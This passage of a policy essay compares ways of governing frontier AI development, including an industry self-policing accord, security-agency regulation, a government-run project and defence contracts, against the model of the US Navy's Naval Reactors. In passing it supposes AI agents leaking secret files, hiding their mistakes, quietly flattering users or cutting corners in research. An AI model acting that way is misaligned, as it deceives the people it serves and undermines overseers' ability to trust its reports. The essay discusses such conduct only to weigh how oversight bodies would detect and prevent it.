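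In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with Trump in which they agreed to police themselves. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Each promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The arrangement resembles the nuclear utilities' Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, except that no public regulator backs it.

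The British institute's position is closer to that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when it reviews a naval reactor. Both give expert advice that the organisation under review can ignore. But the Navy has its own officials who can refuse to let a ship sail and who don't profit when it does, whereas an AI company that ignores the institute's advice makes money from the release.

### Experts who stay

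Many engineers spend their whole careers at Naval Reactors, whereas nobody has worked at the British institute for much more than three years. The institute has been able to recruit, which is a good sign, but a civil servant who could earn far more at a company has a reason to leave. An examiner who hopes to work for a developer may also be reluctant to criticise it.

Long service may be worth less in AI than in reactor design, because detailed knowledge of a 2023 model is little help in judging one from 2026. Some of its value would carry over, since people who had seen several incidents would know which reassurances had turned out to be wrong. A director with a protected term could also refuse an approval without expecting to lose the job over it, which is hard to imagine at the American centre after this year's departures.

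A national-security agency could attract staff by offering a secure career, access to secret information and a sense of public purpose, which already draw mathematicians to the NSA for less than they could earn elsewhere. But its staff would need security clearances, which rule out many foreign researchers and take months to arrange.

### Competition and Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said that no incident had prompted it. So a private company can postpone work for safety without an order from a regulator.

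The six-week delay probably achieves little by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its rivals have not agreed to wait.

How much a delay achieves can depend on whether rivals also wait. Suppose one company would reach a dangerous capability on 1 March and another on 11 March. If only the leader waits six weeks, the capability arrives on 11 March, just ten days later. If both wait six weeks, it arrives on 12 April.

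Only someone with authority over both companies can be sure of getting the full six-week delay. The Navy has this authority over its own laboratories, and it still has dozens of other submarines if it holds one in port. This is a good argument for having a regulator, but a civilian regulator could impose the same delay.

A security agency might be more reluctant to impose delays because it would also be thinking about foreign competitors. Trump's order presents AI as a source of national security and "global AI dominance", and his new task force has a similar aim. An agency with those instructions could take misalignment seriously and still decide that slowing down was the greater danger. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous and spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging people to use immature systems sooner.

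An intelligence agency would have one advantage in judging how long the country could safely wait, because it might know how far behind foreign developers were. A civilian regulator without that information would have to guess, or rely on companies that have an interest in the answer.

### Who would be hurt

A sailor who skips a valve check may drown because of it, whereas an official who approves a doubtful AI model would probably suffer nothing. If the model later caused a catastrophe, the official would share the harm with everyone else, including people who had no say in the approval. Identifiable people would be pressing for approval in the week of the decision. The danger from AI may therefore influence each decision less than the danger on a submarine does, even if it is greater.

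An agency that used the models itself would have a stronger motive to oversee them well. An NSA analyst who relied on an agent to search secret files would want to know whether it might send the files elsewhere or hide its mistakes. The agency also has to defend government computers, so a break-in would directly damage its mission whether the intruder was a spy or a misaligned agent. An agent that quietly flattered its users or cut corners in research would be easier to tolerate, and the agency might take much longer to notice it.

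A security agency's incentive to prevent domestic harms would depend on who is hurt. Trump's order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, so American security officials already have some responsibility for protecting them. Those officials would hear immediately if an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers. But if a hiring system rejected qualified women, many of the applicants would never learn why they had been turned down. Any complaints would go to employment lawyers, and preventing the harm would not be an intelligence agency's job.

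Sharing a danger gives people a reason to look for faults, but it doesn't guarantee that they will take care, since the base commander at Red Hill was drinking the contaminated water. A security agency would not have that reason to look for discrimination by AI models, so another body would have to do it. The committee proposed a separate set of digital rights and legal remedies alongside its safety measures. The body looking for discrimination would also need access to the models, and a security agency that controlled access might not think to share it.

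### Three arrangements

Governments could give security bodies a larger role in at least three ways. They could run their own AI project, write safety terms into defence contracts, or let an agency regulate private developers.

| Navy condition | Agency regulates companies | Government-run project | Defence contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the hazard | No | Yes, for its own models | Partly, for the systems it buys |
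| Power to stop work | With a new law | Yes | Can refuse delivery, but not other sales |
| Experts who stay | Possible, with better pay | Possible, if researchers will join | Needs its own experts to judge the work |
| Freedom from competition | At home, if the rules bind everyone | From markets, but not from foreign rivals | No |
| Operators share the danger | Very little | Partly | Yes, if troops depend on the system |
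| Failure ruins the mission | For some failures | Yes | For military uses |

Regulating private developers would reproduce the fewest of the Navy's conditions, but it is the closest to what exists now and would cover every company in the country. A new law could give the agency the power to refuse approval. The agency would still be checking designs made by others, so it would resemble a civilian nuclear regulator more than Naval Reactors.

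A government-run project would resemble Naval Reactors most closely. The same organisation would design, run and regulate the models, and its engineers would have no customers to lose. But it would also share Naval Reactors' greatest weakness, a single chain of command. A new project in a hurry would start without the habits of written dissent and invited review that partly make up for that weakness at Naval Reactors.

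Secrecy would be another difficulty. Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of the wartime atomic-bomb project, whose secrets reached the Soviet Union despite heavy security. Ord concluded that the important ideas of a secret AI project would leak too, so rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work at the end. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy can badly damage discussion inside an organisation. Naval Reactors kept up a frank discussion among its engineers despite its secrecy, but it had far more time to do so.

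Defence contracts most resemble the Navy's dealings with its suppliers. The Pentagon could require tests, records and the right to inspect, as the Navy does under SUBSAFE when it buys a pipe fitting. It could also pay a fixed fee with no bonus for speed. These terms work well for the Navy because it is the only American customer for a submarine reactor. An AI developer that disliked the terms could refuse them and sell its models to other customers. The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with four AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, while the leading technology firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure.

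A defence customer may also want fewer restrictions than its supplier. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that its models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful product, and it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The dispute was partly about who decides, but Anthropic's argument about reliability concerned accident safety. In the Navy, it is usually the customer that has to impose such limits on the supplier.

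### The argument over security leadership

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for security leadership in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that no start-up could safely handle AI far more capable than people, because companies could not protect their models from foreign spies and competition would leave them no time to solve the alignment problem. He expected a government project to provide better security and a clear chain of command, and he wanted the United States to keep a large enough lead to use some of it for safety.

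Much of this is persuasive. A thief who steals a model also gets any faults it has, and has no reason to respect the developer's safeguards, so protection against theft is part of accident safety. Naval Reactors also shows that a military chain of command can be very careful. But Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the project's leaders being willing to use up their lead. Rickover's successors can hold back a reactor without expecting another navy to overtake them within weeks, but the head of an AI project might expect a rival to do so.

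In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a national race to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose because it raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and damage to democracy. If they are right, a security agency could understand misalignment well and still make it more likely by joining the race. Their argument applies less to an agency that only regulates, especially if it isn't instructed to win the race.

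In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes the narrower objection that the NSA's director currently both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, without any outside check. The director of Naval Reactors largely does the same, so combining the two roles need not lead to disaster. But Naval Reactors at least has its second laboratory and invited outside reviews as checks.

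Liu proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which Pentagon-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would assess the tests and the agencies would keep the final decision. The plan is practical because these centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. They would be less independent of the Pentagon than of the developers. The tests they assessed would also cover only what a model can do to other people's computers, so someone would still have to add a test of what it does when nobody has told it to attack anything.
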